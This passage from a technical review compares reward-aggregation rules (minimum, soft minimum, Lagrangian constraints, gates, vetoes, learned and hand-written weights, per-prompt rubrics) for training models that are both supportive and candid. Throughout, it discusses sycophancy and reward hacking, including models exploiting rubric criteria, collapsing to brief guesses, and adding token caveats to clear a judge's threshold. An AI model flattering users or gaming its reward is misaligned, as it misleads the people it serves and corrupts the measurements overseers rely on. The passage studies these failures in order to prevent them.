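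Tu and colleagues conclude that min-selection helps in proportion to how unbalanced the starting model is, and only while the model stays unbalanced. This fits both sets of conversations, but it also means that part of the main gain, from 0.37 to 0.64, may have come from repairing damage that the fine-tuning had done.

The experiment does not show that the minimum is better than a sum. Tu and colleagues blame additive rewards for lopsided models, but they never trained a model on pairs chosen by the sum of the same scores. They compared the models trained with min-selection only with the same models before this training and with the human supporters. Training on the replies a judge scored highest out of eight might have raised both scores under either rule. They had stored every candidate with its scores, so they could have built the sum-based pairs without any new judging.

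The same Llama judge selected the training pairs and evaluated the results. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fitting that judge's scoring patterns, and the finding that the model beat human supporters deserves particular caution.

Practical help also differs from candour. The rubric scores whether suggestions are specific and usable, but none of its criteria measures whether the reply gives an honest view of the user's conduct. A reply could tell the anxious user that they did nothing wrong, add a sensible tip for raising the subject with the partner, and score well on both attributes. The study is good evidence that a developer can raise two rather different qualities of a supportive reply together, but much weaker evidence about what happens when the user would not welcome honesty.

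### Direct comparisons with a sum

Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, ran the comparison that the min-selection study lacks, though on medical questions. Each question had 5 to 17 criteria, and GPT-4o mini judged whether a reply met each one. Most of their rules first convert every score to a z-score, its distance from the group's average in standard deviations. They then compared the average of the z-scores with the minimum and with a *soft minimum*. For two attributes, the soft minimum is

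advantage = −(1/k) × ln((e^(−k × z_S) + e^(−k × z_C)) / 2)

With k near zero this is the average, and with a very large k it is the minimum. In between, both attributes count, but the weaker one counts more. Setting k = 1 is enough to rank reply B first, with a score of −0.08 against −0.56 for A and −0.58 for C.

The table gives average scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, over five training runs for each method. Montero and colleagues recorded each run's best and final scores.

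| Reward used in training | 7B model, best | 7B model, end | 14B model, best | 14B model, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's single overall score | 0.196 | 0.160 | 0.242 | 0.143 |
| Weighted sum | 0.213 | 0.035 | 0.232 | 0.039 |
| Average of z-scores | 0.192 | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| Minimum of z-scores | 0.190 | 0.041 | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| Soft minimum of z-scores | 0.214 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.217 |

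In the 7-billion-parameter model, the strict minimum was no better than averaging, and its best score was below that of the weighted sum, but in the larger model it beat both. The soft minimum did best overall. At 7 billion parameters, though, its best score was almost the same as the weighted sum's, even though Montero and colleagues had tuned k on that model and test. The soft minimum's clearest advantage was that performance fell less late in training, which would matter less to a developer who saves the model regularly and keeps the best version.

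The results with averaged z-scores show some sign of the problem that the minimum is meant to solve. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.1% for communication quality but only 12.3% for completeness. In a single run at that size, the soft minimum improved completeness and accuracy but lowered communication quality by some amount. Trading some polish for more substance is roughly what one would want for candour, but people seldom find a complete medical answer as unwelcome as being told they behaved badly.

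Other comparisons found small differences. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) changed how a model picks its words without changing its parameters. At each step the model writes 16 possible continuations, and the algorithm shifts weight towards whichever objective is doing worst before choosing one. The objectives were helpfulness and harmlessness, which GPT-4o judged separately. On the worse of the two, the method beat the unmodified model 59.1% of the time, compared with 57.6% for the same procedure with equal weights. In *Self-Harmony* (2025), multiplying rewards instead of adding them slightly sped up early progress on mathematics problems but led to similar final results.

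In *FACES*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest test to emotional support, training a model to respond to distressed people using both text and images. They worried that adding the scores would let a good understanding of the user's situation hide a poor response, and that multiplying them all would make training too sensitive to noise. They compromised by averaging three scores for understanding, then multiplying the average by a score for the choice of support strategy and another for the final reply. Removing this rule had modest and mixed effects. One measure of similarity to reference replies fell from 20.62 to 20.02, and another rose from 9.68 to 9.82. The gap between the model's empathy and that of the reference replies widened from 0.36 to 0.41. None of the scores measured candour.

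A developer can also improve the weaker attribute without changing the aggregation rule. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) does so by choosing more carefully which preference pairs to train on. Its method had the highest average reward in all nine test settings and the highest reward on the worst objective in seven of them. On a safety dataset, it raised both harmlessness and helpfulness, while two rival methods raised harmlessness but lowered helpfulness.

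### Where the minimum goes wrong

A plain minimum gives both attributes the same importance, but a developer may think that one matters more. The Chebyshev rule allows for this by multiplying each attribute's shortfall from a perfect score by a weight, then picking the reply whose larger weighted shortfall is smallest. With a perfect score of 1 on each attribute, reply B wins when the weight on supportiveness is between about 0.38 and 0.65, C wins below that range, and A wins above it. The developer has to choose a weight again, but B, the compromise, now wins over a wide range of weights instead of none.

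Comparable scales are harder to arrange. Suppose a stern judge gave each reply only a third of its present candour score. The minimums would become 0.05 for A, 0.17 for B and 0.20 for C, so C, the blunt reply, would win. The winner under the equal-weight sum would also change, from C to A. B would still have the highest geometric mean, because multiplying every candour score by the same number changes all three geometric means in the same proportion. This is an advantage of the geometric mean, although adding a constant to every candour score could still change its ranking.

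Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measured the gap between a judge's scores for replies that meet a criterion and replies that do not. The gap varied widely between criteria, so equal weights did not give them equal influence. When they used correct labels to rescale a Mistral judge's scores and even out these gaps, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Enlarging the gap on a criterion where the judge barely separates good replies from bad also enlarges the judge's errors. They studied sums of scores, but a minimum of rescaled scores would contain the same enlarged errors.

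An unreliable score can do particular harm when the reward is the minimum of several scores, because one mistakenly low score determines the reward by itself. Montero and colleagues tested this by flipping the judge's verdict on one criterion at random half the time, so that it carried no information. The strict minimum then gave that criterion about 2.1 times an equal share of influence, and the soft minimum gave it about 1.2 times. They detected no harm to the final medical scores, but with only two attributes, a noisy one would be half of the reward.

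The minimum also gives no credit for improving the stronger attribute. A hypothetical reply D that scores 0.49 for supportiveness and 0.95 for candour is almost as kind as B and far more honest, yet the minimum ranks B higher, by 0.50 to 0.49. Breaking ties by the sum does not help, because the two replies are not tied. The geometric mean gives D 0.68 and B 0.52, which is surely the better ranking. This is a good reason to prefer a geometric mean or a soft minimum to the strict minimum.

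B wins partly by being vague, and softer rules do not remove this last difficulty. It tells someone who read a partner's messages for a week that this was "not quite fair". A candour score of 0.50 means that much of the warranted assessment is missing or blurred, and the rules in this family accept that because the reply is about equally lacking in support. Under the geometric mean, a reply as candid as C would need a supportiveness score of at least 0.29 to beat B. That trade-off may be sensible when the user has made a small mistake. If the user is about to do the same thing again, or something worse, a half-candid reply may leave them believing that they have permission, however balanced its two scores are.

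## The case for making candour a condition

Under the geometric mean and similar rules, warmth can still make up for missing candour, though at a worse rate. Other rules prevent this by requiring a reply to be honest enough before its warmth counts. Training then maximises supportiveness among the replies that qualify.

The main argument for making candour a condition is that people act on the assessments they get. If false reassurance leads a user to keep reading their partner's messages, the reply's warmth does nothing for the partner. A cold, honest reply also does harm, but the user can feel the coldness and look for comfort elsewhere, whereas a falsely reassured user has no sign that anything is missing.

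The condition does not require a model to criticise users who did nothing wrong, or to be blunt with users who did something wrong. A reply that is both warm and honest passes any reasonable threshold, so the condition matters most while the policy writes nothing better than replies A, B and C.

### A constraint on average candour

The mildest version requires candour to reach some level c on average. Write E[S] and E[C] for the average supportiveness and candour of the policy's replies. The task is to make E[S] as large as possible while keeping E[C] at or above c. The usual method folds both parts into one expression, called the Lagrangian:

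L = E[S] + λ(E[C] − c)

Training alternates between two steps. The first holds λ fixed and updates the policy to raise L, which is the same as training on the reward S + λC because c is a constant. The second raises λ if average candour is below c and lowers it, though never below zero, if average candour is above c.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) brought this method to language models in *Safe RLHF*, maximising helpfulness with harmlessness as the condition. Crowdworkers ranked replies on each attribute separately and marked every reply as safe or unsafe, using a list of 14 kinds of harm. Asking separate questions made the raters more consistent. They agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, against 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. The team used the harm labels to train a cost model, whose output is positive for harmful replies and negative for harmless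 ones.

The appendix to *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that take images, gives the rule for changing λ:

ln(next λ) = ln(λ) + α × λ × J

Here α is a step size and J is a running average of the cost. For candour, J would be c minus the average candour score. If λ is 1, α is 0.1 and the average candour score is 0.1 below c, λ rises to about 1.01. The method also divides the policy's objective by 1 + λ, which gives supportiveness a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and candour a weight of λ/(1 + λ). These add up to one, so the policy is always training on an ordinary weighted sum, with weights that the data determine once the developer has chosen c.

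With c = 0.6 and the three replies about the partner's messages, the most supportive way to average 0.6 for candour is to give reply A about 44% of the time and reply C the rest, which averages 0.53 for supportiveness. Mixing B and C to the same level of candour would average only 0.47. λ settles at 0.9375, which corresponds to a weight on supportiveness of 16/31, the weight at which A and C tied before. Because their weighted sums are equal, the constraint fixes their proportions. A penalty for drifting from the starting model, as strong as the one assumed earlier, would shift some probability to B, giving shares of about 33% for A, 19% for B and 48% for C. With or without the penalty, most users still get flattery or a scolding.

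Dai and colleagues did better with a constraint, which adjusts the weight λ during training, than with any of the seven fixed weights they tried, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one goal at the other's expense, and the moderate ones, 1 and 2, still fell short of the adjustable λ. This is surprising because in an idealised problem some fixed weight would do as well as the constraint. Their coarse sweep may have missed that weight, or it may help to let the weight change as the model changes. Over three rounds of training with the constraint, with new adversarial prompts added along the way, the share of harmful replies on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the final model more helpful.

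### A constraint on every reply

Dai and colleagues first stated a stricter goal, that every reply be harmless, but relaxed it to an average because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee anything about all possible replies. For candour, an average could hide serious failures, because many people who ask whether they were wrong did nothing wrong. Suppose 80% of users did nothing wrong and get honest reassurance that scores 0.9 for candour, while the other 20% were at fault and get reply A, which scores 0.15. Average candour is 0.75, well above 0.6. λ then falls towards zero and training optimises for warmth alone, even though every user at fault is getting false reassurance.

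*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem "safety compensation". In its smallest example, a model gives one reply with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though its second reply is unsafe. The paper also reports an experiment on a real model whose average cost was already within the limit, although nearly half its replies were unsafe. Training under the average constraint made it no safer.

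Their remedy is to replace each cost with the larger of that cost and zero, so that a very safe reply earns no credit to set against an unsafe one. Safe replies then train the policy for helpfulness alone, and unsafe replies carry a penalty as well. The number of unsafe replies fell in the same experiment. For candour the corresponding reward would be

R = S − λ × max(c − C, 0)

With c = 0.6, reply A falls short by 0.45, B by 0.10 and C not at all. A has the highest reward when λ is below about 1.14, B when it is between 1.14 and 3.5, and C when it is above 3.5. No weighted sum can give B the highest reward, but this formula can, because the penalty stops at the threshold instead of continuing in a straight line. B keeps the highest reward only if the developer holds λ in that middle range. If λ keeps rising for as long as any reply falls short, training ends with C.

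Taken literally, a per-reply constraint leaves only the replies that pass, and the most supportive of them wins.

| Requirement | c = 0.60 | c = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Average candour of at least c | A 44% of the time, C 56% | A 62.5% of the time, C 37.5% |
| Candour of at least c in every reply | Always C | Always B |

Relaxing the threshold therefore has opposite effects under the two constraints. It produces more flattery under the average constraint, but replaces a scolding with a compromise under the per-reply constraint. A developer who says only that a model "must reach 0.45 for candour" has not said whether that applies to the average or to each reply, which matters more than the number.

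Both versions set a goal for training that the trained model can still miss. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the finished model meets even the average constraint, and instead requires the model to be safe with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists further descendants, including one that constrains the whole distribution of costs and one that trains by supervised learning. Its own method leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model writes. All of these methods concern harm, where a model can nearly always comply by refusing, but a refusal gives no candour to a user who asks for an honest opinion.

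### Keeping agreement at its starting level

A developer who cannot say how much candour is enough might require only that training not make the model more flattering. Shapira and colleagues show that, when training is gentle, whether sycophancy increases depends on the sign of the *mean reward gap*: the average reward of replies that agree with a user's false belief minus that of replies that correct it. Both averages are taken over what the starting model writes. Under harder training, a few replies with very high rewards can dominate, and the outcome depends instead on which group has the higher average of e^(R/β).

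The reward gap between agreeing and correcting replies originates with the raters, but it doesn't always favour the replies they usually prefer. In a standard reward model, its sign depends on the average log-odds that an agreeing reply beats a correcting one. Suppose agreeing replies win 60% of the time against nine out of ten correcting replies, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, an unusually good correction. Raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction. A few excellent candid replies in the training data can therefore outweigh a widespread mild preference for agreement.

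Shapira and colleagues measured how common a positive gap is, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies earned the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

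Their remedy subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every agreeing reply. Among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, they look for the one closest to what training would otherwise have produced, and they prove that this penalty yields it:

λ* = max(0, β × ln(m_agree / m_correct))

Each m is the average of e^(R/β) over the starting model's replies in that group. The penalty is zero on prompts where the reward already favours correction.

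In the running example, A agrees with the user and B and C do not. With a weight of 0.52 on supportiveness, training raised A's share from 33% to 43%. Under the formula, a penalty of about 0.020 brings it back to 33%. With a weight of 0.60, A's share would have reached 83%, and the penalty needed is about 0.113. As with Safe RLHF, the developer sets a requirement, and the penalty needed to meet it is calculated from the data.

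The requirement is weak, however, because a third of the users would still hear that they did nothing wrong, as often as the starting model said so. The penalty also depends on knowing which users are mistaken and on detecting agreement reliably. Shapira and colleagues warn that soft endorsement is hard to tell from neutrality and that a policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Since a separate penalty for each prompt would take substantial resources and might not carry over to new prompts, they suggest one shared penalty, which they did not test in a full training run. Papadatos and Freedman had earlier reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score when choosing among several replies, but endorsement penalties tried in reinforcement learning for empathy have been unstable.

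### Crediting warmth only when candour passes

A gate gives a flattering reply no credit for warmth but leaves its other scores unchanged. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) give the best argument so far for gating over weighting, although they worked on mathematics and programming.

Their theoretical model has two pass–fail rewards. The primary reward represents what the developer cares about most, such as a correct answer, and the secondary reward represents a desirable extra, such as brevity. The policy chooses among three kinds of reply. An empty reply earns nothing. An easy reply always earns the secondary reward and earns the primary reward with probability η. A serious reply earns both with probability η, and when it doesn't, it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ.

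Now combine the rewards by any symmetric rule, meaning one that gives the same total if the two scores swap places. If one success is worth v more than none, the easy reply leads the serious one on average by

(1 − η) × (1 − ρ) × v

This is positive whenever η and ρ are both below one. With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and a point for each success, the serious reply earns the primary reward 91% of the time and the easy reply only 10% of the time. Yet the easy reply averages 1.10 points and the serious one 1.01. Li and colleagues prove that an idealised form of GRPO, without sampling noise, then moves all probability to the easy reply from any starting point, even if the policy nearly always writes the serious reply at first.

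Their gate breaks the symmetry. Write P for the primary reward, Q for the secondary one, and b for the size of the bonus:

R = P × (1 + b × Q) / (1 + b)

With b = 1, a wrong answer gets 0 however short it is, a long correct answer gets 0.5 and a short correct answer gets 1. Under this reward, the same idealised training moves all probability to the serious reply, provided that reply sometimes succeeds and b is positive.

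They tested the idea on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with correctness as the primary reward and a length under 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) as the secondary one. The middle column below shows pass@4, the share of held-out problems that the model solves at least once in four attempts.

| Reward used in training | Pass@4 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.076 | 497 |
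| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 310 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.220 | 9 |
| Sum with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 |
| Lower of the two rewards | 0.219 | 9 |
| Gate | 0.581 | 175 |

When the reward was the sum of the correctness and brevity scores, the model stopped reasoning and just guessed. Giving brevity a weight of only 0.1 did not help, because GRPO divides reward differences by the standard deviation within each group of replies. When every reply in a group is wrong, as is common on hard problems, the rewards differ only because of length, and the division makes a gap of 0.1 count as much as a gap of 1.

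The failure of the minimum is a problem for the view that a reply should be scored by its weaker attribute. With pass–fail scores, the minimum rewards only answers that are both short and correct. A long correct answer therefore earns as little as a wrong one, and the easiest strategy is to guess briefly and sometimes be right. The gate still gives a long correct answer half the reward. Wang and colleagues' logarithmic rule does not solve the problem either, because with pass–fail scores it produces the same GRPO advantages as a plain sum.

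Li and colleagues also tried a Lagrangian method, adapted from the constrained RLHF that Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2024, and it reached only 0.222. They applied the constraint to the secondary reward by requiring half the answers to be short, so the result is not evidence against a candour constraint. Once half the answers were short, λ dropped to zero within about twenty steps and only correctness earned reward. The model still went on writing nine-token guesses, probably because it had stopped writing the long solutions that GRPO would have needed to reinforce. A policy that has learned to flatter may be just as hard to correct by changing the reward later.

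The damage was smaller in a larger model. Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 70.8% of the problems in a single attempt after training on correctness alone, 66.3% with the gate and 57.9% with the sum. When the secondary reward was a bonus for negative answers, which correct answers almost never earned, the same model solved 71.1% with the gate and 4.4% with the sum.

Several things would have to be true for warmth to play the role of brevity. Warmth would have to be easier to earn reliably than candour. That is plausible for a model that already tends to flatter, but a flat "you were wrong" is also easy to write, and if candour were the easier reward, blunt replies would take over by the same theorem. Many replies would also have to have one attribute without the other, because when almost every good reply has both, η is close to one and the easy reply's lead nearly vanishes. The least likely condition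 is that a judge could recognise candour about as dependably as a program checks arithmetic. The theorem also assumes pass–fail scores, whereas supportiveness and candour come in degrees. The experiments are therefore a good reason to expect trouble from adding the two scores when warmth is easy to earn, but they do not measure how much.

Applying Li and colleagues' method to supportiveness and candour needs care, because the method does not let the developer choose the primary reward. Instead, they train a copy of the model briefly on each reward alone and choose the reward that changes the model least, because they expect an easily exploited reward to push a model into strange new behaviour. In every setting they tried, this method selected correctness. But they concede that a small change does not guarantee agreement with what the developer wants. A model that is already warm might change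 very little when trained for warmth. Whether candour should come first is a question of values, and the developer should answer it directly.

Gated training also had the side effect of shortening wrong answers, even though the gate did not reward them for being short. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, 38.6% of the answers after gated training were short and wrong, and 16.4% were short and right. After training on correctness alone, only 11.4% of answers were short. Gated warmth might likewise make the replies that fail on candour warmer, and so more persuasive.

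### Vetoes and strict priority

A veto goes further than a gate by cancelling all credit when a reply fails. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, built vetoes into Rubicon. In early training runs, their model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. They collected replies with suspiciously high scores, sorted the tricks into types, wrote a "defence rubric" against them and applied it in all later stages. They credit the rubric with preventing collapses and allowing longer training, but give no figures for its separate effect.

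The rubric gives a reply zero, whatever its other merits, if the first sentence praises the user's question or if the reply praises itself anywhere. "This is a great question" fails. Telling users that they behaved well does not, because the rubric doesn't cover their conduct, so reply A would pass if it opened with sympathy instead of a compliment on the question. Rubicon's rubric for empathy doesn't test for such praise either. It covers the emotional connection, the insight and the writing. The trained model rose from 73.35 to 79.55 on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence, but that gain could have come with either more endorsement or less. Rubicon is evidence that a veto can suppress stock phrases, but recognising unwarranted endorsement requires a judgement about the facts of the user's case.

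*Lexicographic* order gives candour the strictest priority. It ranks replies by candour and uses supportiveness only to break ties. Finely graded scores almost never tie, so reply C, with 0.95 for candour and 0.20 for supportiveness, would rank above a reply with 0.94 and 0.90, which hardly anyone would want. A developer can avoid this by treating all replies above a threshold as equally candid, which turns the rule back into the per-reply constraint.

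Training can also give one goal priority by teaching it first. Huang and colleagues found that training on creative and empathetic tasks alone lowered scores on two tests of following instructions by 5.9 and 6.0 points. They therefore trained Rubicon on strict instructions first and on empathy and creativity afterwards. The finished model lost 1.85 points on one of the two tests and gained 4.50 on the other. Teaching the condition first evidently helps, but the schedule doesn't prevent the second stage from weakening what the first one taught.

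*ProSocialAlign* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) applies lexicographic order to emotionally charged conversations. It first removes harm, then pursues sensitivity, empathy, a non-judgemental tone, truthfulness and helpfulness, with weights that the user can set. To remove harm, the researchers train a copy of the model on harmful answers, find the parameters that changed most and shift the original model's parameters in the opposite direction. A second model, trained on preferences for the five attributes, then adjusts the probability of each next word as the system generates a reply. Shifting parameters makes harmful text less likely but doesn't rule it out, so avoiding harm has a weaker priority than a strict lexicographic order would give it.

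On a set of 1,400 sensitive prompts, a Llama 3 model with this system scored 0.829 for matching the requested weights, compared with 0.693 when the team put the weights in the prompt instead. But truthfulness belongs to the second stage, where a user can trade it for empathy. On an established safety dataset, the system ranked first for empathy and helpfulness, second for sensitivity and tone, and third or lower for truthfulness. To make candour a condition, a developer would have to move truthfulness into the first stage, which Banerjee and colleagues did not try.

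### What a threshold costs

A strict condition can leave a model with nothing to learn from. If the policy writes only replies like A and B and the threshold is 0.6, a veto gives them all zero, and GRPO has no differences to work with. The same thing happens in Li and colleagues' model when no reply ever earns the primary reward, and training is very slow when success is merely rare. The remedy is to keep the graded candour score and gate only the warmth:

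R = C + S if C is at least c, and R = C otherwise

With c = 0.6, A now scores 0.15, B scores 0.50 and C scores 1.15. In a group of only A and B, training favours B and so moves towards candour even though neither reply passes. A developer can also start with a low threshold and raise it.

Misjudgement is harder to deal with. A reply that warmly clears the user of blame, then adds that it may be worth reflecting on how the partner feels, deserves perhaps 0.30 for candour. If that caveat moves the judge's score from 0.59 to 0.61, the reward under this rule jumps from 0.59 to 1.51, assuming a supportiveness of 0.90. Under an equal-weight sum, the same change adds only 0.01. A threshold thus gives the policy a strong incentive to find wording that lifts the judge's score just above it, and token caveats are an obvious candidate. If the judge instead wrongly scores an honest reply below the threshold,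 the reply gets no credit for its kindness.

Experience with safety suggests that such mistakes would be common. Dai and colleagues' cost model classified 95.62% of test replies correctly in the first round of training but only about 85% in each of the next two, and harm is probably easier to spot than a missing verdict. Developers can do what Huang and colleagues did and read the replies that score suspiciously well, then add the tricks they find to the rubric. They can also have people check a sample of the replies that pass. Developers have to keep doing this throughout training, because the policy will keep producing new wordings for the gate to judge.

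Finally, once a reply passes the threshold, extra candour earns it no further credit. Under a per-reply constraint of 0.45, B beats the hypothetical reply D (0.49 for supportiveness, 0.95 for candour) by 0.55 to 0.49, much as it did under the minimum. The formula above corrects this by giving credit for candour beyond the threshold. With c = 0.45, D scores 1.44, C 1.15 and B 1.05. But C now beats B as well, because above the threshold the rule is a weighted sum with equal weights. The developer is therefore choosing a weight again, as well as a threshold.

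That seems a reasonable trade-off. With the threshold, reply A earns nothing for its warmth, and the weight only affects the choice among replies that are honest enough, where a poor choice does less damage. The developer still has to define "honest enough". A threshold of 0.45 accepts reply B's vague verdict, while 0.60 accepts only the scolding reply unless the policy has written something better. The lower threshold would be sensible for a user who forgot a friend's birthday.

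## The case for letting the situation decide

A threshold low enough for a forgotten birthday may be too low for a user who is about to do lasting harm, and the same reasoning applies to weights. Someone who writes that the house feels empty since their mother's funeral has not asked for an assessment. Someone who asks whether a business plan justifies a loan needs an honest verdict more than sympathy. Any fixed weight will suit one of them better than the other, so supporters of this view let the weight depend on the prompt x:

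R = w(x) × S + (1 − w(x)) × C

GRPO compares only replies to the same prompt, so the weight is constant within each group, and each group trains as it would under an ordinary weighted sum. The bereaved user and the borrower can therefore have different weights in the same training run. But reply B, which doesn't score highest under any fixed weight, can't score highest under this rule either.

A careful judge of candour would reduce the need for a varying weight. The bereaved user's message calls for no assessment, so a reply that offers only sympathy leaves nothing out and should score well. A cruder judge that rewards frank advice everywhere would push a model into advising people who only want company. Models already make this mistake. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) tested 18 models on 230 requests for help, including 35 in which a distressed user needed only empathy.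 The seven models it classes as frontier offered unrequested problem-solving in 8.2% of those cases, and three small open models did so in 31.7%.

### A gate learned from votes

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built an early reward model of this kind, ArmoRM, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They considered fixed weights too rigid, because safety should count heavily when a request is dangerous and hardly at all when it is a maths problem.

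ArmoRM starts with a Llama-3 model of 8 billion parameters, which converts a prompt and a reply into a list of numbers. Each of 19 linear regressions then uses that list to predict the rating for one attribute. The attributes include honesty, truthfulness, safety and verbosity, but not emotional support. The ratings came from eight datasets with different scales, so the team rescaled them all to run from 0 to 1.

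A small *gating network* then takes the model's representation of the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights that add up to one. Unlike Li and colleagues' gate, which tests the reply, this one uses only the prompt. Most of the 19 scores tended to be higher for longer replies, so the team subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each. The reward is the weighted sum of the corrected scores.

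To train the gate, they froze everything else and used ten sets of paired replies, with an overall winner marked in each pair. They fitted the gate like an ordinary reward model, except that they multiplied the gap between the two rewards by a scaling factor s, which is also learned. Training finds the weights with which the attribute scores best reproduce the overall choices, so nobody specifies the right weights for a prompt.

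ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two replies. An ordinary reward model of the same size scored 83.6, and a model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. The comparison didn't include a version of ArmoRM that combined the same 19 scores with fixed weights, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the gate. A later method, *MiCRo* (2025), doesn't use attribute ratings. It uses ordinary votes to learn several reward functions, each representing a subpopulation of raters, and weights them according to the prompt.

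Training on overall votes has a consequence for candour. For the question about the partner's messages, reply A's reward exceeds reply C's by 0.75w − 0.80(1 − w), or 1.55w − 0.80. If a share p of raters prefer A to C, the gate fits their choices best at

w = (0.80 + ln(p / (1 − p)) / s) / 1.55

If s is 10, and 70% of raters prefer A when the user sounds upset but only 30% do when the user sounds calm, the gate learns a weight on supportiveness of about 0.57 for the upset user and 0.46 for the calm one. These weights fall on either side of the tie at 0.516, so the assistant tells the upset user that they did nothing wrong and tells the calm user the opposite, although both did the same thing. Whatever the value of s, A wins whenever more than half the raters prefer it. Some of them may have liked only its warmth, but the gate can't give warmth more weight without giving candour less.

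*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a shift of this kind. Its system, CARE, writes a new rubric for every turn of a conversation and divides the weight among three kinds of empathy: cognitive (understanding the user's view and sometimes reframing it), affective (recognising and validating feelings) and proactive (helping the user to act). None of these is candour, although reframing comes closest.

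The team first trained the rubric writer on about 1,500 examples built from existing support dialogues. At that stage, cognitive empathy had the largest weight almost regardless of the user's emotion. They then trained it on 2,800 pairs of replies, with three people judging each pair. These judgments moved the weights towards comfort. Affective empathy now had the largest weight until about the eighth turn, and it generally gained weight when the user's emotions were negative.

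That shift may be right for people who come for support, and it did not make the trained models effusive. When Huang, Han and colleagues used CARE to replace the rewards in two existing training methods, all three AI judges rated the new models less warm than those trained with the original rewards. But if the rubric had included a candour score, the same training could have given candour less weight just when a user was upset.

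### Categories written by hand

Developers who distrust the votes can write the gate themselves. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI method that does this for dangerous or sensitive requests. OpenAI developed it partly because raters fill gaps in their instructions with their own habits. When ranking replies about self-harm, some raters favoured those that gave an American suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries.

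The method sorts requests into categories, and the category determines which kind of reply the reward favours. A request for malware calls for a hard refusal, which contains only a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. A user who expresses a wish to self-harm should get a soft refusal. This must gently encourage the user to seek help and include an apology that acknowledges their emotional state. It must not criticise the user's request or values, and preferably should not prescribe solutions. Harmless requests should get a full answer, even on sensitive subjects.

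Each kind of reply has its own list of yes-or-no statements, such as "contains an apology". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of a given reply, and the reward is

R = helpfulness score + sum of (weight × probability) over the statements

To set the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four replies to each prompt: an ideal one, two flawed ones and one with forbidden content. They then adjusted the weights until the total reward ranked the replies in the order the rules required.

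Human reviewers found that 97.3% of the resulting model's replies were free of unsafe content and that it answered 97.0% of harmless requests. For a model trained on human safety ratings, the figures were 100% and 84.7%. The automatic sorting agreed with human labels for 96% of the prompts it marked for a soft refusal, but an expressed wish to self-harm is probably easier to recognise than unease about a relationship. With the default mix of training prompts, the model was poor at soft refusals. It improved when the team increased the number of soft-refusal prompts from about a quarter of the number of harmless prompts to roughly the same number. A developer who adds a category for distress will therefore need enough examples of it.

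The second attribute here is safety, so the results do not show what happens to candour. The rule against criticism is sensible for someone who is suicidal. If a developer put every upset user in the same category, the anxious user could never get reply C and might not get reply B either. But an outsider can read a written rule and object to it, which is much harder with a policy stored in the parameters of a gating network. It is also much harder when developers assign a tone to each subject area and fine-tune a model on the results.

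### A rubric for each prompt

Many developers now replace a handful of categories with a rubric for each prompt. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes how rubric-based rewards extend reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers. The language model that writes the rubrics then chooses the weights. In one version of *Rubrics as Rewards*, an essential item has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3.

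Suppose a rubric for the anxious user's question gives one graded score for acknowledging the distress and another for giving an honest verdict. The labels then imply a weight on supportiveness, and that weight determines which reply ranks higher.

| Acknowledging distress | Honest verdict | Implied w | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | Optional | 0.77 | A |
| Essential | Important | 0.59 | A |
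| Essential | Essential | 0.50 | C |
| Optional | Essential | 0.23 | C |

If the rubric writer calls the verdict "important" instead of "essential", training will favour flattery. A developer would have to read the rubrics to notice.

Prompt-specific rubrics train better models, at least on the tasks researchers have tried. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a fixed list of general criteria with equal weights did worse than rubrics written for each medical or scientific question. Huang, Han and colleagues tested adaptive weights and adaptive criteria separately in conversations with simulated users. Their full system, which adapts both, scored 91.4. It scored 64.2 with equal weights and criteria written for each turn, and 41.6 with adaptive weights and fixed criteria. Adapting the criteria therefore helped more than adapting how much each kind of empathy counts.

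Good rubrics also depend on good reference material. On one set of medical questions, a model trained with rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9%, while one trained with rubrics written without them scored 32.0%. A quarrel between partners has no reference answer, so a rubric writer has little to check its idea of an honest verdict against.

### When the message is both

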